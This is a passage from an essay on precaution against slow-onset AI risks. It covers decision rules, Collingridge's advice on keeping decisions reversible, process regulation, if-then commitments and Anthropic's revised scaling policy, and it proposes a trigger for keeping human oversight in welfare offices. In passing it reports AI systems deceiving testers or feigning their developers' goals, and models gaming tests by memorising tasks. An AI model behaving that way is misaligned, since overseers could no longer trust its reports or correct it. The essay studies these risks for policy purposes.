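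Defenders of precaution disagree about hard cases, such as one from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A lake is dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate will save it. The chemical would also harm animals that drink the water. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5.

| | The treatment is needed and works | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
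|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding the chemical. Another rule, *minimax regret*, is to minimise the most you could lose by choosing wrongly. That loss is at most 5 for adding the chemical and at most 7 for doing nothing, so this rule favours adding the chemical. Each rule has defenders who consider it the right form of precaution.

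Restricting AI might have the same structure. If the restrictions could fail to prevent disempowerment and still leave a surveillance state behind, the worst outcome would come from trying to prevent the harm, and doing nothing would be the maximin choice.

### Steel's consistency requirement

Steel's version of the precautionary principle starts from the Rio Declaration's idea that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction when a threat is serious. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he adds a requirement of *proportionality*, which has two parts. *Consistency* means that a rule that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly precaution among those the rule can consistently recommend. In practice, people first decide how safe they want to be, then choose the weakest knowledge condition that gives consistent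 advice.

If a precautionary rule required only that harm be possible, it would recommend banning refrigerators because their hum might be harmful, and also recommend against the ban because it might cause food poisoning. The rule would therefore have to require more, such as a scientifically plausible mechanism for the harm. Bacteria growing in warm food provide one and the hum doesn't, so the rule would then recommend only against the ban.

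Steel explains that a fixed minimum of evidence doesn't solve the same problem, because the harmful effects of a precaution may also meet the minimum. The rule then still recommends both for and against the precaution. This could happen with a worldwide licensing system for AI, if disempowerment without the system and entrenched surveillance with it both have a plausible mechanism. People might then raise the knowledge condition until only one danger meets it, or look for a measure that doesn't create the other danger. For example, a law requiring welfare offices to keep enough trained staff to decide claims without AI wouldn't involve monitoring anyone's computer.

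Of these rules, Steel's does the most to answer the objection, but its efficiency requirement only compares precautions with each other. Suppose a danger has a plausible mechanism and a one-in-a-million probability, and the cheapest precaution that meets the safety target is very expensive. The rule could still recommend that precaution, unless the expense itself counted as a serious harm. So people also need to weigh the precaution's cost against the probability of the danger.

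### A screening test

These rules suggest a test for any danger whose proof may come too late:

1. Some evidence supports the mechanism independently of the prediction.
2. There is a reason, and not just an assertion, why proof would come late.
3. The cost of the measure fits the probability of the harm.
4. The measure doesn't create an equally serious danger with equally good support.
5. Supporters of the measure say in advance what would lead them to end it.

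The evidence for the mechanism can be incomplete. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Resnik requires threats to be plausible, and judges plausibility by features such as precision, simplicity, precedent and agreement with what scientists already know. People may find a threat plausible but very unlikely, so they also need the third condition. The fifth condition guards against campaigners treating every possible finding as a reason to continue.

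The results for four dangers are roughly as follows:

| Condition | CFCs in 1974 | Refrigerator hum | Gradual disempowerment | Slow harm from restricting AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent support | Good | None | Some | Some |
| Reason for late proof | Good | None | Plausible | Plausible for stagnation and surveillance, weak for monopoly |
| Cost fits probability | Yes for spray cans | No | Depends on the measure | Depends on the restriction |
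| No equal danger from the measure | Yes for spray cans | No | Doubtful for a worldwide halt | Doubtful for a refusal to restrict anything |
| Conditions for stopping | Easy to state | None | Mostly missing | Mostly missing |

#### CFCs in 1974

The case for acting on the prediction that CFCs would destroy ozone was strong before anyone had seen the damage. Proof would come late because the gases take years to reach the stratosphere, but scientists could check this and the chemistry without waiting for ozone to disappear. Manufacturers also had cheap substitutes for the CFCs in spray cans. Some of these caught fire more easily, but manufacturers already knew how to control that danger. Supporters of a ban could have promised to drop it if instruments in the stratosphere found none of the chlorine compounds that the theory predicted.

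A ban on CFCs in refrigeration would have failed the test in 1974, because people needed to keep their food cold and there was no equally good substitute. The test's result depends on the proposed measure as well as the danger. It is also easy to judge a prediction too generously when we know it came true. In 1974 nobody had yet reviewed the theory thoroughly, and a careful government could reasonably have spent some time checking the chemistry before banning anything.

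#### The invented danger

The campaigner against refrigerators can't explain how they would cause harm, why the proof would come late, or what to do about food poisoning. A more persuasive campaigner might say that the hum disturbs people's sleep, that tired people are irritable, that irritable people trust each other less, that distrust spreads, and that a society can't recover from it. Some of these steps are plausible. But if each independently has a 50% chance of being true and strong enough to matter, the chance that all five are is only about 3%.

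That wouldn't justify a ban, but it might justify requiring manufacturers to fit quieter motors. This seems acceptable to me, because quieter motors would help some people sleep even if the rest of the story was nonsense. An imagined danger does less harm when people judge each measure separately than when they accept the danger and then use it to justify anything.

#### Gradual disempowerment

The case for gradual disempowerment also has several steps: AI takes over most work, people's share of income falls, governments stop depending on them, institutions stop serving them, and people can't reverse the change. If each of these five steps has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a 3% probability, the same as the refrigerator story. If each has an 80% chance, the probability is 33%. Moderate disagreements about the steps can therefore put the probability on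 either side of a threshold such as 8.3%. Counting other routes to the same outcome, such as the cultural one, would raise the total.

Evidence from outside AI distinguishes the hypothesis from the invented danger. Political scientists can study whether governments that rely on oil revenue respond less to their citizens. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and still is one, so a state that stops depending on taxpayers doesn't always ignore them. But Norway still needs its people's work, and if the hypothesis is right, it may one day need much less of it. Studies like these can strengthen or weaken the case for the mechanism long before anyone can observe disempowerment.

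Kulveit and colleagues also explain why proof might come late, since prosperity could hide the loss and weakened institutions could fail to correct it. This gives a reason to expect a delay, but it doesn't prove that people would notice too late. Their supporters mostly haven't said what would make them abandon a measure. They could fix this fairly easily, for example by promising to support repeal if labour's share of income was still near 60% ten years after AI became able to do most work.

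Whether acting is worth the cost depends on the measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worldwide halt to AI development would cost 40 and remove 60% of a harm of 100. The halt would be worthwhile only if the probability of harm were above 67%, and enforcing it might require the kind of surveillance that people fear. A measure that cost 0.5 and removed 10% of the harm would be worthwhile above 5%. Ethics Unwrapped expresses doubt that the precautionary principle can help with AI while experts disagree so much about the facts. That is a fair conclusion about whether to develop AI at all, but the test can still distinguish between these two measures.

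#### The mirror-image danger

There is also independent evidence that restricting AI could cause slow harm. Economists can study whether costly licences have protected large companies in other industries, and historians can find emergency powers that outlasted the emergency. In some ways this evidence is more direct than the evidence for disempowerment, because governments have regulated many technologies before.

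Some of the three harms would take longer to prove than others. Officials can measure market shares and prices every year, so they may detect a monopoly while they can still break it up. Stagnation is harder to detect because nobody can observe the inventions that were never made, though researchers could compare countries with different rules. Surveillance could become the hardest to correct if it silenced the people who might complain.

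A proposal to refuse every restriction on AI fails the fourth condition because it leaves gradual disempowerment unopposed. The mirror-image argument is a strong objection to restrictions that require widespread monitoring or that only the largest companies can afford to follow, but a weak objection to a law about staffing in welfare offices.

### Where people still have to use judgement

The test doesn't specify how much independent support is enough. Like oil revenue, revenue from AI companies doesn't require many workers, but an AI company can move abroad more easily than an oilfield can. Two people could therefore apply the test honestly and disagree about whether the mechanism is well supported or speculative, depending on how similar they think the two kinds of revenue are.

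Comparing two dangers is also difficult if neither has a reliable probability. A company that sells AI will tend to find good evidence that restrictions do harm, and a campaigner against AI will tend to find it for disempowerment. It would help if the same people assessed both dangers by the same standard, so that analogies with oil states and with emergency powers either both counted as evidence or both counted as speculation.

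A strict demand for a mechanism can exclude real dangers. In the 1840s the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer new mothers died when doctors washed their hands in a chlorine solution, but he couldn't convincingly explain why. The hospital would have been wrong to wait for germ theory before acting. Direct evidence of an effect can therefore replace a mechanism, though for a slow-onset risk that evidence may arrive late.

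The test also can't help with a danger that nobody has thought of. Boyer-Kassem cites a view that precaution matters most when people don't know all the possible outcomes, with ozone loss from CFCs as one example. In 1973 a government could have checked every known danger of spray cans against the five conditions and still missed ozone loss.

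## What can be done before the evidence is decisive?

People who fail to foresee a danger can still limit the damage if the technology is easy to change. David Collingridge developed this idea in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), starting from what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it, and by the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

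Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Later the problems were obvious, but so much else depended on cars that changing them meant changing many other things. Some parts of a technology stay easier to change than others. American refiners eventually removed lead from petrol, but most American cities still depend on cars.

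Collingridge's claim is weaker than premise 3, which says decisive evidence comes after the last chance to act. He wrote that control is "not rarely impossible", meaning often but not always, so in many cases people can still act late if they are willing to pay for it.

### Decisions that are easy to correct

Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people could discover and undo a mistake quickly and cheaply. He thought attempts to predict the effects of new technologies would keep failing, but he didn't want to ban the technologies.

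Genus and Stirling list several ways to do this. A society can keep more than one technical option in use and prefer many small units to a few large ones. If nobody knows what it would cost to fix a mistake, people can choose an option with low fixed costs, because they lose less if they have to abandon it. Collingridge distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. He found these features in nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle.

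Collingridge also rejected the view that a decision is rational only if people can fully justify it. A rule that forbids action before decisive evidence applies that view to regulation. He thought mistakes were unavoidable, so he cared more about how soon people would notice a mistake and how much harm it would do.

Genus and Stirling think that scholars cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedy. They admire the remedy, but point out that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in decisions about it without explaining how to identify them or how they could influence powerful organisations. If gradual disempowerment is real, nearly everyone is affected, so identifying them is easy, but giving them influence is much harder because they are losing it.

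Genus and Stirling also doubt that small, reversible steps are enough for a problem such as climate change, which may require large changes quickly. They concede that this tension remains even though small steps can add up to a big change. Trial and error would face the same difficulty if a harm from AI doubled every year.

Adam Thierer, an American writer on technology policy, has a different objection. According to the online encyclopedia entry *Collingridge dilemma*, he thinks the dilemma contains "an implicit solution", which is "preemptive control" of technologies while they are young. This is a fair complaint about people who cite only the dilemma, since it can seem to imply that governments should restrict a technology while they still can. It is less fair to Collingridge, whose remedy applies to regulations too and would count against a rule that nobody could repeal. But Collingridge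 also thought that society should avoid decisions it can't take in small steps, which could exclude a technology that works only on a large scale, so the objection has some merit even against him.

### Keeping AI easy to reverse

A welfare office that uses AI to decide claims could follow Collingridge's advice. It could introduce AI for one type of claim at a time, sign contracts it can cancel within a year, buy from two suppliers, and keep enough trained staff to decide claims without AI.

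Companies that train the most advanced models need enormous data centres, which have most of the features Collingridge distrusted. But their customers can often stop renting a model at short notice, provided they still have the staff to do the work.

Collingridge described a trap in energy policy that he called the "hedging circle". Planners expected demand for power to grow, so they increased the supply. Consumers responded by using more, which seemed to prove the forecast right. The welfare office could fall into a similar trap if it stopped training clerks because it expected AI to replace them.

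Collingridge also saw competition as an obstacle, because it reduces the number of options that people consider. A firm that keeps spare staff has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues give this as one reason they expect people to lose influence. A public office has no such rival, so it can more easily keep spare staff.

Croy's main criticism is that making mistakes easier to correct costs money, and nobody can tell how much to spend without some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. Collingridge thought such predictions were impossible for a new technology. If he was right, Croy argues, Collingridge's advice is useless in particular cases.

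An example with invented numbers shows how much prediction the advice requires. Suppose that over five years the welfare office would save 50 by replacing all its staff with AI, and 40 by replacing most of them and keeping the rest in reserve. If relying on AI is a mistake, correcting it costs 60 without the reserve and 10 with it. Keeping the reserve saves more on average if the probability of a mistake is above 20%.

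Croy is right that the office needs some estimate, but it only has to judge whether the probability is above or below 20%. That is far easier than proving that AI will fail. If the office can't judge even that, it could follow Croy's suggestion and pursue a variety of options, including some that are easy to correct. Half the country's offices could keep a reserve and half could do without, and after a few years the government would know more about which works better.

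### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule.

They argue that if scientists don't know whether an ingredient is harmful, that can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, though not necessarily a decisive one. But it is also a reason to require labels now, because labels help people find out. Someone who says we know too little about AI to regulate it may therefore have a good argument against a ban but a bad one against mandatory record-keeping.

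Casper and colleagues use the same distinction to defend rules that apply only to models above a certain cost or amount of computing power. Cost and computing power are poor measures of danger, which was part of Governor Newsom's complaint about SB 1047. A government that uses them to restrict models may restrict a harmless one, but if it uses them only to decide which models developers must register, a mistake leads at worst to unnecessary paperwork.

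They propose 15 goals, all of them process rules. Governments could require developers to:

- register their most advanced models, including those that they don't release
- let independent assessors examine the risks and publish what they find
- monitor how people use a model after its release, and report on its effects
- report serious incidents promptly
- leave whistleblowers unpunished.

Courts could also compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. Casper and colleagues emphasize documents because companies currently have a reason not to write things down. Lawyers warn that an engineer's email about a possible fault may help the other side win a lawsuit. If the law requires a company to assess and record its risks, the company can no longer protect itself by remaining ignorant of them.

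One objection is that these measures would burden developers too heavily. Casper and colleagues reply that process rules usually cost much less than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to meet the most demanding requirements, such as risk assessments. This answers the objection for those three companies, but small developers may not be able to afford the same duties. A law would also add less the more large companies already do voluntarily.

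Another objection is that information gathered under process rules will lead to stricter rules or to lawsuits. Casper and colleagues accept that this happens and can harm companies. But they argue that if legislators later restrict AI, it will be because the evidence persuaded them, and a democracy shouldn't be protected from information about the products it uses. I find this convincing for information about risks, but less so for a register of who runs powerful models, which a government could also use for surveillance.

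One kind of rule can also have the effect of the other. Suppose a law requires an independent assessor to examine every advanced model before its release, but only one assessor is qualified and the queue is two years long. The law limits only how developers work, yet it has the same effect as a two-year ban. A legislature could avoid this by letting developers release a model if its assessment isn't finished within, say, 60 days.

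### Deciding in advance what would trigger action

Records and assessments don't help if nobody acts on them. An *if-then commitment* specifies in advance what evidence will lead to what action. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

His main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The "if" part is a *tripwire*, which the model crosses if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The "then" part requires the developer to release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and to store it where terrorists are highly unlikely to be able to steal it. A developer that can't meet both requirements shouldn't release or even keep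 the model.

Karnofsky thinks such a commitment could appeal to people who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive. Someone who expects it next year also expects the safeguards to take effect then, while someone who expects it never to arrive thinks developers will pay for little more than the tests. They have to agree that the safeguards would be worth their cost once a model had crossed the tripwire, but they don't have to agree on how likely the harm is.

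It is hard to know when that has happened. The ideal experiment would give some novices the model, give others only a search engine, and see which group could make and release a weapon. Nobody can run it, so developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the tripwire, while one that does well may or may not be close. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, making the safeguards compulsory when tests suggest that a model is getting near, so that people have time to respond.

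*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the worry that people ignore tripwires when they reach them. It imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause if an AI system appeared to be deceptive or pretended to share its developers' goals. It argues that AI systems have now done, or nearly done, these things and that companies should pause. People may have become used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. They may also have learned that the imagined tripwire was too crude, because a model can deceive someone in a test without being able to do much harm. Nobody made this commitment in 2020, so the example can't show whether people would keep a real one.

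### Do the commitments survive competition?

Anthropic made a real commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which said it would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026). On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause.

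Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the reason. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. The company now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it clearly has a significant lead, or if all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that their own models are safe and it can't yet do the same. In an April update, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

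The original commitment had exceptions too. Williams and Freund point out that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor. The second version broadened this to any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund blame Anthropic for not correcting them.

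Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, led the revision. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he describes how the old policy affected the company's judgement. The staff who had to decide whether a model was over certain thresholds knew that if they said it was, Anthropic would have to pause or slow down, which would greatly harm the company and, he thought, do little for the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't believe that anyone made an unreasonable decision.

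Karnofsky also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can prove neither safety nor danger. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed a low risk of helping to create weapons. More than nine months later, after a great deal of work, including a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If a company in this position paused alone, Karnofsky expects that others would mostly think it was raising a false alarm.

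The evidence on a slow-onset risk could stay inconclusive for decades. The outcome would then depend on who had the burden of proof, as it did for leaded petrol. Anthropic's original policy put the burden on the developer, and the company found that it couldn't meet it alone and keep up with its rivals.

Karnofsky was defending his own decision, so his account deserves some caution. He also believes that the policy led Anthropic to build much better defences against "jailbreaks", which are tricks that get a model to break its rules, than it would have built otherwise. The work involved many departments, but the company could keep selling its models while doing it. The commitment seems to have worked when it was demanding but let the company carry on, and to have failed when it might have stopped the business. This is one company's experience, though it fits what most people would expect of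 a voluntary promise.

Anthropic and Karnofsky disagree about whether companies face a collective action problem, which affects what could replace the promise. The policy describes one in which each company would slow down if it could be sure that the others would too. Promises that depend on what competitors do can help with that. Karnofsky doubts that today's companies are in this situation, because some that are close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If even one capable company sees a pause that way, the condition for the others to slow down may never be met.

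Karnofsky also wrote that he didn't believe any leading company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's pauses later in 2026 followed particular incidents, so they don't show whether a company would keep such a promise when nothing had visibly gone wrong.

Williams and Freund were unhappy with the revision at first, but came to think it was better to be honest about the limits of a promise than to make one nobody will keep. They welcome the new risk reports, which Anthropic will publish every three to six months and which will also cover some models it uses only internally. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return, and that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. They add that if the problem is collective action, the company should campaign harder for regulation.

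### Would reporting laws reveal a slow loss of influence?

A law can bind all the companies in its territory, which removes part of the competitive problem. Several recent laws require AI developers to report on risks, and Williams and Freund say that company policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Those policies address catastrophes that a model might cause or help cause, such as a biological weapons attack. Gradual disempowerment is a different kind of harm, so reports designed for catastrophes may not cover it.

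California's SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, according to Williams and Freund. As enacted in 2025, the law defines such a risk by what could happen in a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. That definition leaves out a slow loss of human influence, which doesn't happen in a single incident. If thousands of firms hired fewer juniors and dozens of agencies stopped training clerks, developers could file complete and honest reports every quarter without mentioning any of it. The RAISE Act also focuses on severe harm from advanced models. Illinois's SB 315 would reveal a slow loss of influence only if it required reports on how much work and decision-making had passed from people to AI.

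The European law comes closest. Its definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable negative effects on "society as a whole", which is broad enough to cover gradual disempowerment. When Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, they credited only the European Union with requiring reports on the uses and effects of models after release. But a developer could reasonably say that its model adds very little to a change that many models are causing together. The developer also can't observe most of the effects that matter. The company that supplies the welfare office may know how many claims its model handles, but not whether the staff could still handle them without it.

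To learn that, a government would have to ask the organisations that *use* AI. It could survey a random sample of employers and public offices each year, asking how many decisions AI makes, how often staff overrule it, and how long the organisation could operate if it were switched off. This would be a process rule in Casper and colleagues' sense. A few thousand organisations would be enough for national estimates, so most small firms would never have to fill in a form.

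### A worked trigger

A government could combine these ideas in an if-then commitment for one slow harm, the loss of human oversight of AI in welfare offices. Suppose the country has 50 offices, and testers insert errors into the AI's recommendations in practice cases. Staff currently catch 80% of these errors. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Part of the commitment | What it says |
|---|---|
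| Indicator | The number of errors that staff catch in 100 practice cases, each containing one error, which outside auditors prepare every year |
| Threshold | Staff catch fewer than 70, and again fewer than 70 in a new set of 100 cases within three months |
| Response | The office stops extending AI to new types of claim, and staff decide a random tenth of claims without it, until they catch at least 80 errors in a yearly test |
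| Expiry | The commitment ends on 31 December 2034 unless the legislature renews it |

The retest is meant to prevent false alarms. If an office's true rate is still 80%, it has about a 0.6% chance of scoring below 70 in one test through bad luck. The chance of doing so twice is about 1 in 27,000. Over eight years, there is less than a 2% chance that any of the 50 offices will face the response by mistake.

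The threshold is well above the level that the government fears, for the same reason that Karnofsky wants a buffer. Suppose the true rate falls by 5 percentage points a year and reaches 50% in six years, and that below 50% an office no longer has enough skilled people to train the others. If retraining takes two years, it has to start by the end of the fourth year. A threshold of 70 has about a 99% chance of triggering the response by then. A threshold of 50 would usually trigger it in the sixth year or later, at least two years too late.

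Anthropic's experience suggests two further precautions. Outside auditors should run the test and a central fund should pay for the response, so that an office loses little by failing and has less reason to hide a failure. The auditors should also change the planted errors every year and keep them secret. Otherwise staff could learn to spot those errors and still miss real ones, much as an AI model can do well on a test by memorising similar tasks.

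The response is cheap and reversible, and it would help claimants even if gradual disempowerment were a false alarm, because staff would be better able to catch mistakes. Before the office spends money on retraining, it should give some staff longer to check the same cases, to see whether they were only short of time.

A trigger for the whole economy would be harder to write, because labour's share of national income could fall below 55% for reasons unrelated to AI, and no auditor could repeat the test three months later to check. The first response should therefore be weaker. For example, if the share stayed below 55% for two years, the government could be required to publish an investigation into the cause and draft a tax on AI companies' profits, without yet imposing it. If the investigators concluded that AI was the cause, the legislature could vote on the tax at once, without waiting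 for it to be drafted. Otherwise, the government would have wasted only the cost of the investigation and the drafting.
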